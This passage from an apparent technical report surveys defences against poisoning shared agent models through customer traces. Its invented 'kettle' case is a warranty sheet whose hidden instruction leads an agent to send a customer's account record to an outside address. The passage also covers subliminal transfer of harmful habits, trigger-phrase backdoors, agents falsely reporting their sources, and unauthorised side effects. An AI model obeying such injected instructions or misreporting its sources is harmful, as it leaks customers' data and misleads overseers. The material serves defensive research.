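The controls show that part of the one-step effect is unrelated to deletion. All the teachers wrote short plans that committed to one action immediately, and students that copied this style sometimes committed to a destructive action. In the simulation, both controls chose a destructive action first about as often as the original model, but the student of the deletion teacher still did so in 24.9% of cases. The size of the effect is uncertain because the three one-step runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The training examples were also much simpler than customer traces, since they were plans averaging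 about eleven words, with no tool outputs.

A stronger filter did not help. The researchers told a 14-billion-parameter model to reject any plan that hinted at deletion, and it removed only one of the 1,200 plans from the three runs. After retraining, the average rate was 41.8%, no lower than before. The keyword filter may even have passed on some information about the deletion teacher's habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of that teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the habit affected which tasks remained in the training data. This cannot fully explain the effect, because it persisted in larger models whose plans mostly survived the filter.

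The evidence on changing the base model is mixed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that subliminal learning does not appear when teacher and student come from different base models. But when Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the Llama teacher's plans, the share of tasks in which it chose a destructive action first rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. The Qwen test had no control, and this 9.3-point rise is smaller than the 15.2-point rise that the random-task control produced in Llama, so it may reflect the style of the plans rather than the teacher's habit. Using a different base model probably reduces the risk, but these results do not establish that doing so eliminates it.

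Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to choose destructive actions only when a trigger phrase was present, and its students did not inherit the behaviour. This may be the most relevant result for the kettle attack, because a model that leaks records only after reading a hostile document might likewise fail to pass this behaviour on through clean sessions. The researchers caution that this teacher had learned its habit less strongly, which could also explain the result.

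If the provider returns to an earlier clean version of the shared model and retrains it on the screened traces, the model could still pick up the compromised version's habit, even if every trace passes inspection. The compromised version may have produced many of those traces, and a model can learn another model's traits from data that shows no sign of them. This effect, called subliminal learning, is best established when the two models share a base, as they do here.

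Researchers have begun to test defences that change the training process instead of the data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a method called liminal training more consistent than paraphrasing the data or freezing some of the model's layers. Liu and colleagues limit how far the student model can move in the direction of a particular trait, so the provider must know which trait to guard against. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to discover an unknown trait. One teacher model produces datasets for several different tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the same base model. The resulting weight changes add different skills but share the hidden trait.

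Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations. For the kettle attack, these tests would have to include hostile documents, since the model behaves normally without them. After a known compromise, discarding every trace from the affected version would be safer, including those that passed the screen. The provider can do that only if each trace is labeled with the model version that produced it.

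## Recording the source of each part of a trace and limiting each tenant's share

Besides the model version, a provider needs to know what each agent read and where the text came from, so that it can find every session that read a certain warranty sheet. Logs often lack these facts, and preparing data for training can remove more of them. *HazardAuditor* (2026) describes training a model to recognise unsafe agent sessions. It converts traces to a format that keeps the content, a label and the reason for the label, but drops timestamps and platform-specific telemetry. The converted traces are enough to train a detector, but they lack details a provider would need to investigate an attack months later.

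### A provenance record for the kettle session

A provenance record is stored with a trace and lists where each part of the trace came from and what that part influenced. The entries below are invented and use the part numbers from the annotated trace.

| Field | Entry for the kettle session |
|---|---|
| Tenant | Shop A, stored as a code |
| Session | Number 48213, 3 March |
| Model version | Release 31 |
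| Tool descriptions (part 2) | Maker, version and hash of each, such as "sending tool, outside maker, version 4, hash 9c1e" |
| Passages the agent read | Part 3: written by the shopper. Part 5: attached by the shopper, writer unknown. Part 7: shop A's database |
| Links from passages to actions | Part 5 to part 8 (same address). Part 7 to part 9 (same amount, £40) |
| Origin of the label | Ticket system (closed) and shopper (thumbs up) |
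| Consent to training | Shop A's setting was on, under the January terms |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. Changing one character of the text changes the hash, so the provider can detect an edited tool description even if the tool's maker kept the old version number. The provider must also keep one copy of each description, because it cannot recover the text from the hash.

If de-identification deletes the tenant's name, the provider can no longer count or remove that tenant's traces. Replacing the name with a code avoids this problem, as long as few people can look up which tenant the code stands for. The consent field stores the setting and terms that applied during the session, because either may change later.

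The software that runs the agent should record the source of each part of a trace, because a hostile tenant or a hijacked model could falsify a record it wrote itself. Wang and colleagues found little sign that the systems they surveyed protect traces against later changes, for example with digital signatures. Such protection matters more when users run the agents on their own machines, as in SkillClaw, than when the provider keeps its own logs.

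### Linking a passage to an action

The links are the hardest field to fill in. Software can log that the warranty sheet was in the model's context when the model sent the record. But the sheet was also there when the model issued the refund, so the log alone doesn't show which action the sheet caused. Wang and colleagues therefore separate links that software logged, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared itself. They consider declared links the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions.

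In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) built a defence on declared links. They instruct the agent to report where it got each argument of each tool call, and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. In the kettle session, the agent should report that it copied the outside address from the warranty sheet. A hijacked agent might name the shopper as the source instead, so the system checks whether the value appears in the claimed source and searches for it in text from untrusted tools. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these checks reduce but do not remove the need to trust the agent's reports.

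In the headline result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless sessions, but the researchers had fitted its rules to the same sessions they tested it on. On sessions kept out of the fitting, the same version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless sessions. It blocked the largest number of harmless sessions in shopping and GitHub tasks, where legitimate actions often use values from pages that outsiders wrote. A provider that screened training data this way could lose many of its examples of these tasks.

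Declared links also create a training risk that Sequeira and colleagues did not study. The agent writes the source fields itself, so ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce them. If a hijacked agent falsely records the shopper as the source of the address, training on that trace could teach the model to misreport sources. The provider should remove these fields from the trace before training and keep them only in the record.

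Rerunning a step gives better evidence of what caused an action. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a separate system despite its name, pauses the agent after a tool returns text. It removes passages that try to direct the agent, leaves the rest unchanged, including the user's request, and asks the model for its next action again without carrying it out. If the planned action disappears, it probably depended on the removed text. In the kettle session, the call that sends the record should disappear and the refund should remain.

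Zhang and colleagues tried 949 attacks on each of three models, and none succeeded. The system intervened in 2 to 5% of harmless tasks. In a separate test with delayed attacks and attacks spread over several sources, 11 of 96 succeeded. On harmless tasks, the system raised the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0. A provider could limit the extra calls by rerunning only the suspicious steps of stored traces, using the saved tool outputs.

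Removing one passage at a time can miss the cause when another passage says the same thing. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well this method separates inputs that influenced an output from inputs that did not. On duplicated content it scored between 54 and 69, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. If the shopper had attached two sheets with the same false rule, removing either one alone might not prevent the harmful call, and the test would then identify neither sheet as a cause.

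### The least trusted input

Systems that track trust in data usually apply a simple propagation rule, under which an output is no more trusted than its least trusted input:

t(output) = min( t(input₁), …, t(inputₙ) )

*APPA* (2026) combines the trust levels in an agent session by taking the minimum, so the session's level can fall but never rise. *SPA* (2026) also applies this rule to the output of a model without tools. Otherwise, an attacker's text would become trusted once the model summarised it.

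In the kettle session, 2 stands for the shop and the software company, 1 for the shopper, and 0 for unknown writers. We assume the software company has checked and approved every tool description.

| Part | Trust |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2: Standing instructions and tool descriptions | 2 |
| 3: Refund request | 1 |
| 4: Call to read the attachment | 1 |
| 5: Warranty sheet | 0 |
| 6: Call to look up the order | 0 |
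| 7: Order record | 2, or 0 if the rule also counts the call that selected it |
| 8: Call to send the account record | 0 |
| 9: Call to refund £40 | 0 |
| 10: Reply to the shopper | 0 |

The model wrote five of these parts, and four of them, including the correct refund, have a trust level of 0. The levels would be the same if the warranty sheet were harmless or if the agent had ignored the sheet's instruction. A provider that trained only on actions with a level of at least 1 would keep only the decision to open the attachment.

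The longer a session runs, the more likely it is to contain outside text. If each step has a 10% chance of bringing some in (an invented rate), the chance that a session contains some after 20 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The labels end up covering everything, so they no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion.

The rule is fairly accurate for a single model call. Xu and colleagues examined calls to language models in open-source programs and found that only 12 to 14% of the inputs had no influence on the output. But an agent makes many calls, and the unnecessary labels from each call carry over to the next.

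Their tool, Sightline, removes some of these labels by measuring how much attention the model gave each input. A model can attend to an input without using it, so the researchers trained Sightline on examples marked with the inputs the model had used. When they set it to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed 44 to 66% of the false ones. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels without letting through any attack that the security rules were meant to block.

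Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. At the slower speed, checking one action in each of a million traces would take about 56 hours, a hundredth of the time estimated for AttnTrace, though long traces would probably take longer. The 1% miss rate depends on new calls resembling the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker has a strong incentive to write text that leads to different calls.

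### How CaMeL and FIDES limit the spread

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. Both build on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and calls tools while a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. In the kettle session, the planner might receive notice that an attachment exists but none of its text. If the next step depends on whether the warranty has expired, the planner can query the quarantined model. FIDES can restrict that model's answer to yes or no, so the answer cannot contain the false instruction to send out the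 record.

FIDES also checks each important call against a written policy before it runs. A policy might forbid sending messages when the planner has seen untrusted text, or allow a customer's record to go only to people on a list. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks, FIDES stopped every injection with suitable policies, but attacks still worked with the policies off. With policies on and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same restrictions.

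CaMeL works out the permitted steps and data flows from the user's request, then enforces them as the agent runs. Sequeira and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system on two benchmarks. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of harmless sessions, and took 26.6 seconds per session instead of about 4 or 5. This was a competitor's test, and some tasks were designed to make the agent change its plan as it learned more. CaMeL also denies access to anything unlabeled by default, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns can block legitimate work without anyone noticing.

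*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the design by letting a separate agent both read untrusted text and call tools, under restrictions that tighten after it reads the text. The separate agent returns a labeled answer, and the main agent's trust level stays the same as long as that answer remains sealed.

Tracking labels remains difficult even in these systems. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 140 cases in which untrusted text did not influence the agent's action, and FIDES wrongly marked 94 of them as influenced. FIDES also missed the influence in 23 of 40 cases in which the text affected the agent's choice of action but supplied none of the action's data. The paper's own tool, NeuroTaint, made 1 error on the first set and 3 on the second. But it raised a false alarm in all 14 cases in which several sources covered the same topic, while FIDES did so in 9.

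### What carries over to training data

The provider can save the labels and policy decisions with each trace. For example, if a policy blocked the call to send the record, the provider can use the saved decision to exclude that call from training.

The two models' outputs can also go into separate datasets. The planner's traces would show tool use, with variable names in place of the hostile text. The quarantined model's traces would contain hostile text but no tool calls. Separating them should reduce the number of hijacked traces, but a model trained only on the planner's traces would have no examples of an agent reading hostile text and resisting it. That model might then be less safe for a travel agency whose agent reads documents directly.

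The trust assumptions carry over less well to training. FIDES trusts the user's input and the tool descriptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that similar systems also trust the user and the tools' code. Trusting the user makes sense during a session, because shop A is entitled to instruct its own agent, but that does not entitle it to decide how the travel agency's agent behaves. A training record therefore needs a second trust value for each part, showing how far the provider lets that part influence the shared model. Text that a tenant typed might get a high value for the session and a low one for training.

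The propagation rule is useless when applied to training itself, because a single training trace with a trust level of 0 gives the new model, and everything it writes for every tenant, a trust level of 0. Security researchers allow exceptions through endorsement, a decision to treat chosen untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. A provider that trains on customers' traces makes such a decision for each trace, whether or not it records the decision.

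Run-time labels also describe only the text in the model's context. Suppose training has taught the shared model to send out customer records when it gets an ordinary refund request. When the travel agency's agent does this, everything in its context may come from trusted sources, so a rule about untrusted text would allow it to send the records. A rule about who may receive a customer's record would still block it. The travel agency therefore needs both kinds of rule, even if its agent never reads a hostile document.

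### The same origin for honest and hostile text

Two shoppers each attach a warranty sheet, one genuine and one containing the false instruction. The records list both sheets as attached by a shopper, with the writer unknown. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem for agents in general. Honest and injected content can arrive through the same approved tool, so their provenance can be similar.

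The researchers support the point with results from ProvSEEK, an earlier system that reconstructs where an agent's information came from. On the same benchmark, ProvSEEK intervened in 51 to 56% of harmless tasks, yet 14 to 18% of attacks still succeeded. These results fit the explanation, but they did not directly measure how similar the provenance of honest and hostile content was.

A trusted origin doesn't make a statement true either. If an employee of shop A enters £400 in the order database instead of £40, the record will correctly show the database as the source of a wrong refund. Rerunning the step has the same limitation. In a set of attacks designed to defeat AgentSentry, 2 of the 19 that worked without a defence also worked against it. Both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so the system found no instruction to remove.

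### Using the record after an attack

The record is most useful once the provider knows what to look for. Suppose the maker of the sending tool reports that an intruder changed the tool's description for two days in March. The provider can search for the hash of the altered description and exclude every session that loaded it, including those in which the agent never called the tool. Excluding sessions by date would also remove those that still used the old description, and excluding them by tool name would remove every session that had ever loaded the tool.

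An investigation can also start from the harm. If the travel agency reports that its agent sent out a customer's record, the provider can look for training traces with a similar call and check which passages or tool descriptions they share. This can't prove that those traces caused the behaviour, because many honest sessions may use the same tool. For stronger evidence, the provider can retrain the model without the suspect traces and see whether the behaviour disappears. Training results vary by chance, so the provider may need to train the model several times with the traces and several times without them.

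Until a corrected model is ready, the provider can return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. To choose the right checkpoint, it needs a list of the traces that went into each update. If the first suspect trace entered release 31, release 30 is the latest version without it. If the training loop produces a new version every five hours and the provider discovers an attack after a week, it could have to discard about 34 updates. It would then have to decide which of the week's traces it could use again, because compromised versions would have produced many of them.

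All of this requires the provider to keep the records after training ends. Keeping them creates a privacy risk, because they link customers to sessions for as long as a model is in use. The provider can reduce that risk by storing hashes and codes separately from the conversations and limiting who can combine them.

### A cap for each tenant

A record also lets the provider count how much each tenant contributes. In the invented example from the first section, a hostile tenant ran 10,000 sessions and got an average of 200 hijacked traces into the training set. Suppose the provider first picks at most 500 of each tenant's sessions at random, then applies its other checks. The expected number falls to

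500 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10

In most of the experiments on agents, ten poisoned examples would have been too few to change the model, although some small adapters needed only about 15.

If the provider instead filters first and then picks 500 traces at random from those that passed, the average rises to 25, because sessions that the filters remove no longer count toward the cap. A tenant who also gives bad ratings to the sessions in which the agent refused could ensure that only hijacked sessions pass. There would be at most 400 of those in this example, so a cap of 500 would not remove any.

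The hostile tenant can defeat the cap more directly by dividing its 10,000 sessions among 20 false accounts. Each account stays within the limit, and the expected number returns to 20 × 10 = 200. The provider can make this harder by checking identities, requiring payment, and applying one cap to all accounts that share an owner or a payment method, but these measures cannot guarantee that 20 accounts belong to 20 customers.

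A cap per tenant also does little against an outside attacker whose warranty sheet reaches many honest shops. The provider could instead limit the number of traces that contain the same outside passage or tool description. The record of sources makes this limit possible, but an attacker could get around it by publishing many differently worded sheets.

Caps also remove legitimate data. If a service has ten large customers that run 50,000 sessions each and 1,000 small ones that run 500 each, a cap of 500 sessions per customer would cut the total from 1,000,000 to 505,000. All the lost sessions would come from the large customers, whose work might differ from everyone else's.

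### A mathematical limit on one tenant's influence

A cap limits how many traces a tenant supplies, but not how strongly each one affects the model. Differential privacy limits that effect. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set, but the same limit applies to poisoned traces.

Let P be the probability that training without one tenant's traces produces a certain outcome, such as a model that sends out records after reading the warranty sheet. Let P′ be the probability when the provider includes that tenant's traces. Training with tenant-level differential privacy guarantees that

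P′ ≤ e^ε · P + δ

The provider chooses ε, and a smaller value gives a stricter limit. The number δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If P is 1%, ε is 1 and δ is negligible, then P′ is at most 2.7%, whatever the tenant writes in its traces and however many it supplies.

To limit each tenant's influence on the shared model, the provider combines all of a tenant's traces in an update into one proposed change to the weights. If that change exceeds a fixed size, the provider shrinks it. The provider then adds up the changes from all tenants and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides any one tenant's contribution but has much less effect on patterns that many tenants share.

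The guarantee weakens quickly when tenants work together. For k tenants, the multiplier becomes e^(kε), and the allowance for failure also grows. With four colluding tenants and ε = 1, the upper limit on the probability of a 1% outcome rises to about 55%. With five, it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits that probability. To keep the 2.7% limit against 20 fake accounts, the provider would need to set ε to 0.05 for each account, which requires roughly 20 times as much noise.

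The calculation also depends on whether differential privacy is applied to whole tenants or to individual training examples. Many systems apply it to individual examples, so a hostile tenant with 200 hijacked traces would count as 200 separate contributors, and the guarantee would not meaningfully limit that tenant's total influence.

The noise makes the model worse. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google said it performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. A provider that fine-tunes a capable model would probably lose less, but protecting whole tenants requires more noise than protecting short sequences, unless there are very many tenants. The guarantee also limits useful influence as strictly as harmful influence. If only one travel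 agency knows how to handle an unusual type of ticket, the shared model is unlikely to learn it from that agency's traces.

### Separate adapters

The provider can avoid mixing tenants' traces altogether by leaving the shared weights unchanged and training a separate adapter for each tenant. An adapter adds a small correction to a large table of weights W, so that the model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical adapter size of 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The provider can therefore store thousands of adapters and load the right one for each customer.

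If shop A's traces contain an attack, training changes only shop A's adapter, so the attack does not reach the travel agency. Unlike caps and differential privacy, separate adapters do not protect less well when an attacker opens more accounts, since each fake account changes only its own adapter. The attack's effects are also easier to undo, because the provider can delete one adapter without affecting other customers.

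However, tenants no longer learn from each other. In the OpenClaw-RL test, the model took longer to learn users' preferences when each user trained a separate copy. A small shop may have too few sessions to train a useful adapter. Shop A also remains exposed to a stranger's warranty sheet. That exposure may be greater than before, because the shop's adapter learns from fewer clean sessions from other customers.

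If the provider later merges the tenants' adapters into the shared model, or trains the shared model on text that the adapted models wrote, an attack on one tenant could again reach the others. A provider could train high-risk behaviour, such as sending data, only in each tenant's adapter, and use pooled traces only for skills that are easier to check, such as formatting a reply. This split is untested as a defence against hijacked traces.

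### What official guidance and EU law require

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cyber agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published voluntary guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends using reliable sources, tracking where data came from, and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. It also recommends keeping provenance records in a signed database where people can add entries but cannot alter earlier ones unnoticed. Signatures would show that nobody had changed the kettle trace since the provider stored it, but the false instruction was already in the trace by then.

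Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article does not require any particular method, such as recording the source of training data or capping each tenant's share of it.

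The EU planned to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that handles kettle refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but one that sorts job applications probably would, even if both ran on the same shared model.

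## Taking labels and rewards only from trusted sources

A hijacked trace changes a model only if training treats the harmful action as something to repeat. In the kettle case, a closed ticket and a thumbs up were enough to make that happen. Trusted-label separation means taking labels only from sources that tenant-supplied or external content cannot write to or influence. The provider can still train on customers' sessions, but nothing written in a session helps determine what the model learns from it.

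A provider that follows this rule needs to control where each reward or target action comes from and who can mark a source as trusted. Otherwise, an attacker who can change the marks can supply rewards without breaking the rule. Suppose a provider accepts rewards only from "verified" tools, but lets each shop verify its own tools on a settings page. A hostile shop can verify its own tool and use it to reward any behaviour it likes. OpenClaw had a similar fault at run time when it labelled group-chat messages as the user's.

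The papers discussed below do not use the term "trusted-label separation", but they cover parts of the idea as procedure-aware or side-effect-aware evaluation, and as adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does discuss trust labels, but these are marks on an agent's input that show the model which text may give it instructions. The *SecPO* software puts untrusted text in a separate message type, which the text cannot change, though the text can still imitate the markers of a trusted message. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of imitation hijacked an undefended 4-billion-parameter model in 46% of tasks, compared with 25% for a plain instruction to ignore earlier instructions.

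### A true label that rewards a leak

Suppose the provider ignores the shopper's thumbs up and takes its label from the payment system, which shows a £40 refund on the right order. Nobody has tampered with the payment record, and the label "task completed" is true. Training still rewards the call that sent the account record away, because it applies the label to the whole session.

A side-effect check changes the reward to

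reward = C × (1 − S)

where C is 1 if the agent completed the task, and S is 1 if it also did something the task did not authorise. For a refund, the provider might authorise reading the attachment, looking up the order, refunding the approved amount and replying to the shopper. Sending the record to an outside address is not on the list, so S is 1 and the kettle session earns nothing.

The table applies both rewards to an invented group of 16 attempts at the kettle task, using the GRPO weights explained in the first section.

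| What the agent did | Attempts | Weight if only completion counts | Weight with side-effect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued the refund and nothing else | 4 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Issued the refund and sent the record | 8 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Did not issue the refund | 4 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

With the check, training discourages the leak instead of reinforcing it. But it also discourages giving up less strongly, because giving up now scores no worse than leaking. He and colleagues warn that a single score for the whole session can teach an agent to stop work whenever it meets suspicious text. If all 16 attempts leak, every reward is zero, so no attempt beats the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

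He et al. trained models with a reward of this form. They had planted the injections themselves, so S only had to record whether the agent carried out the planted task. A provider using live traces does not know what the attacker wanted, so it has to define what each task allows.

A completion label would reward an attack whenever the agent also completed the user's task. Chen and colleagues examined 140 attacks that still succeeded against their hardened model on DTaP, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks with injections. In 75 of them (54%), the agent also completed the user's task. In one of these cases, the user asked a coding agent to repair a software environment, and text in a project file said that the tests required an extra program with weak cryptography. The agent made the repair and wrote the program.

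Agents also make unauthorised changes when no attacker is involved. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 office tasks with a fixed, rule-based check for such changes. Across 11 models, agents made them in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. The rate was highest when the request was ambiguous. Some of the tasks contain deliberate traps, so ordinary work may produce fewer of these errors. Even so, a provider that rewards completion alone is probably already reinforcing some unauthorised actions.

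### Five sources for a label

No single source covers every attack, and each one discards information that a provider might want.

| Source of the label | What it stops | What it loses | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in verified systems | False claims of success in the agent's or a tool's text | Whether the agent explained things correctly | Extra actions that leave those records unchanged |
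| A judge that sees actions but no outside text | Instructions and claims aimed at the judge | Whether a document justified the action | Normal actions with false values, such as a £55 refund |
| A check for unauthorised side effects | Extra actions in a completed task | Useful steps that are not on the list | Leaks through permitted actions, such as the reply |
| Staff who label a sample of sessions | Text that fools a model but not a person | Everything outside the sample | Rare attacks, and text that also fools people |
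| A test set that no tenant can write to | Updates that fail the tests despite good live ratings | New kinds of work that the tests lack | Triggers that the tests lack |

**Verified records.** *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for sessions that reach the right final state while breaking mandatory rules. It also points out that the final database can be correct even when the agent misinformed the user. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for broken rules in sessions with a perfect score on τ², a benchmark that grades the final database and the agent's final message. It found 723 instances, most of them minor. The most common, with 449 instances, was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. These results show that grading only the final state misses broken procedural rules, but they don't show that it often misses serious harm.

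The provider also has to consider who could falsify the records. A stranger with a warranty sheet cannot write to shop A's order database, but shop A can. If shop A is the attacker, it can approve a refund of any size in the database, and the agent's decision will look correct. The provider would then need a record that the shop does not control, such as one from the payment company.

Studies collected by Al Masoud and colleagues show that the text a judge reads can change its verdict, so the simplest protection is to remove outside text from the judge's input. The provider has to remove the agent's stated reasoning too, because it may repeat the attacker's claims. A tool call can also carry text, for example in the body of an email, so a safer input might list only the type of tool, the type of recipient and the amount. The customer's request is the hardest part to remove, because the judge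 needs it to know what the customer authorised. The provider could replace the request with a task type from a fixed list, such as "refund on one order", but would lose the details of unusual requests.

**Human labels.** A random sample small enough for staff to label will usually miss rare attacks. If 100 of 1,000,000 traces are hijacked and staff label 2,000, the chance that they see even one hijacked trace is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. A sample is more useful for testing an automatic grader. Chen and colleagues read 1,024 outputs by hand to check a rule that counted an attack as successful only if nine verdicts from three judge models agreed. The rule made no errors, while the benchmark's usual method, a search for a telltale word, wrongly reported 67 successes. However, the attacks targeted the model, so this check did not test whether the rule holds up when attacks target the judges.

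A provider uses **protected tests**, which tenants cannot edit, to decide whether to release an update, not to decide what a single trace should teach. A fixed set of attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a model hardened with an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, obeyed 2.2% of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo. When an attacking model could rewrite its injection up to 800 times per task, it succeeded on 78.8% of a smaller set of tasks. The provider therefore also needs an attacker that adapts to each new version.

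### Replacing the obeyed action

A reward can make the leak less likely, but it does not show the model what to do instead. Trusted relabelling does. The provider keeps the hostile text in the trace and replaces the action that obeyed it with the correct one. In the kettle case, the loss for the harmful step, which was −log p(send the record | refund request, hostile passage), becomes

−log p(refund £40 | refund request, hostile passage)

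The model now learns from the same warranty sheet to continue with the refund. This also solves the problem of the group in which all 16 attempts leaked, because training no longer depends on an attempt taking the correct action by chance.

The correct action must come from a source that the hostile text could not influence. One training method that He and colleagues tested runs the original model on a task without the injection and records its actions. It then inserts the injection into what the agent read and trains the model to take the recorded actions anyway. *RAISED*, mentioned earlier, follows the same principle.

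In these experiments, the researchers know which words to remove because they added them. A provider that starts from a real hijacked trace must first find the passage. If it removes the wrong one, the original model may obey the attack again, and the harmful action will then enter training with a trusted label. The original model must also predate the attack. A tool's reply to the old action may make no sense after the new one, so the provider can end the trace at the corrected step or rerun the rest in a simulation.

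### SecPO

Chen and colleagues apply the same principle to preference tuning, choosing the preferred and rejected responses without user votes. They take an ordinary request with some accompanying data and hide a second instruction in the data. The preferred response y⁺ is what the unmodified model writes when the hidden instruction is absent, and the rejected response y⁻ is what it writes when it follows that instruction.

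Meta-SecAlign trains on similar pairs using DPO. Chen and colleagues argue that this leaves a weakness in the loss, because DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy *that is reading the injected input*. The frozen copy tends to obey injections, so the loss discourages the model from moving far away from obedience. Their method, SecPO, gives the frozen copy the clean input instead:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x_injected) / π_ref(y⁺|x_clean) ) − log( π(y⁻|x_injected) / π_ref(y⁻|x_clean) ) ] )

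The change alters how much each example affects the weights. Let m stand for everything inside σ. Each example's effect is scaled by σ(−m), which shrinks as m grows. At the start of training, m is 0 for every example under DPO. Under SecPO it starts lower for examples in which the injection strongly affected the frozen copy, say at −4. Once training has raised both values by 4, the scaling factor has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.02 under DPO and from 0.98 to 0.5 under SecPO, so SecPO is still training on the example when DPO has almost stopped.

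The other change was to train on stronger attacks. For each example, one model proposed eight wordings of the injection in each round, the model in training responded, and a judge scored the responses. After 30 rounds, the best of the 240 attempts went into training. Chen and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model, then reused the stored attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. The table gives results for the larger model.

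| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts per task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Both changes reduced the attack success rate. On a separate set of instruction-following tasks, an adaptive attack succeeded 93.7% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, 60.9% after training on the stronger attacks with DPO, and 13.3% with SecPO as well.

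The 19,157 training pairs came from a public set of instructions and contained no agent traces, yet the resistance carried over to agents. A provider could therefore train a model to resist attacks without using any tenant's sessions.

The method assumes that the software correctly marks untrusted text and that the user is honest, so it does not protect against a hostile tenant who types instructions to its own agent. Many of the attacks that still worked presented a harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, as the kettle sheet does. Chen and colleagues also expect attackers to turn to misleading information, such as a false bug report, for which the correct response is harder to define.

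### More attacks, weaker defence

If training on attacks builds resistance, training on more attacks should build more. He and colleagues tested this with two automatic attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran each tool against two small models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then trained the models to resist, using either supervised fine-tuning on correct actions or reinforcement learning with the reward described above. To test the trained models, they tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from another benchmark and reported the highest success rate.

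| Model and training | RL-Hammer attacks | PISmith attacks | PIPETTE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

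PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The only large difference was with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other three comparisons the difference was one or two tasks out of 40, and on Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates apply to tasks already known to be vulnerable.

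Nor does the study show that large collections are harmful. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, collected the most attacks of all and gave the best defence in every comparison. They think variety explains the results. An attack tool that discovers one good trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can earn reward indefinitely by rewording it. PIPETTE has a language model describe how each successful attack works, and builds a list of strategies from the descriptions. A new attack then earns an extra reward of

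success × (1 − how well the known strategies explain it)

so a reworded version of an old trick earns almost nothing extra. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The collections also differed in size and sampling, and nobody has compared the model that scores the explanations with human judgement.

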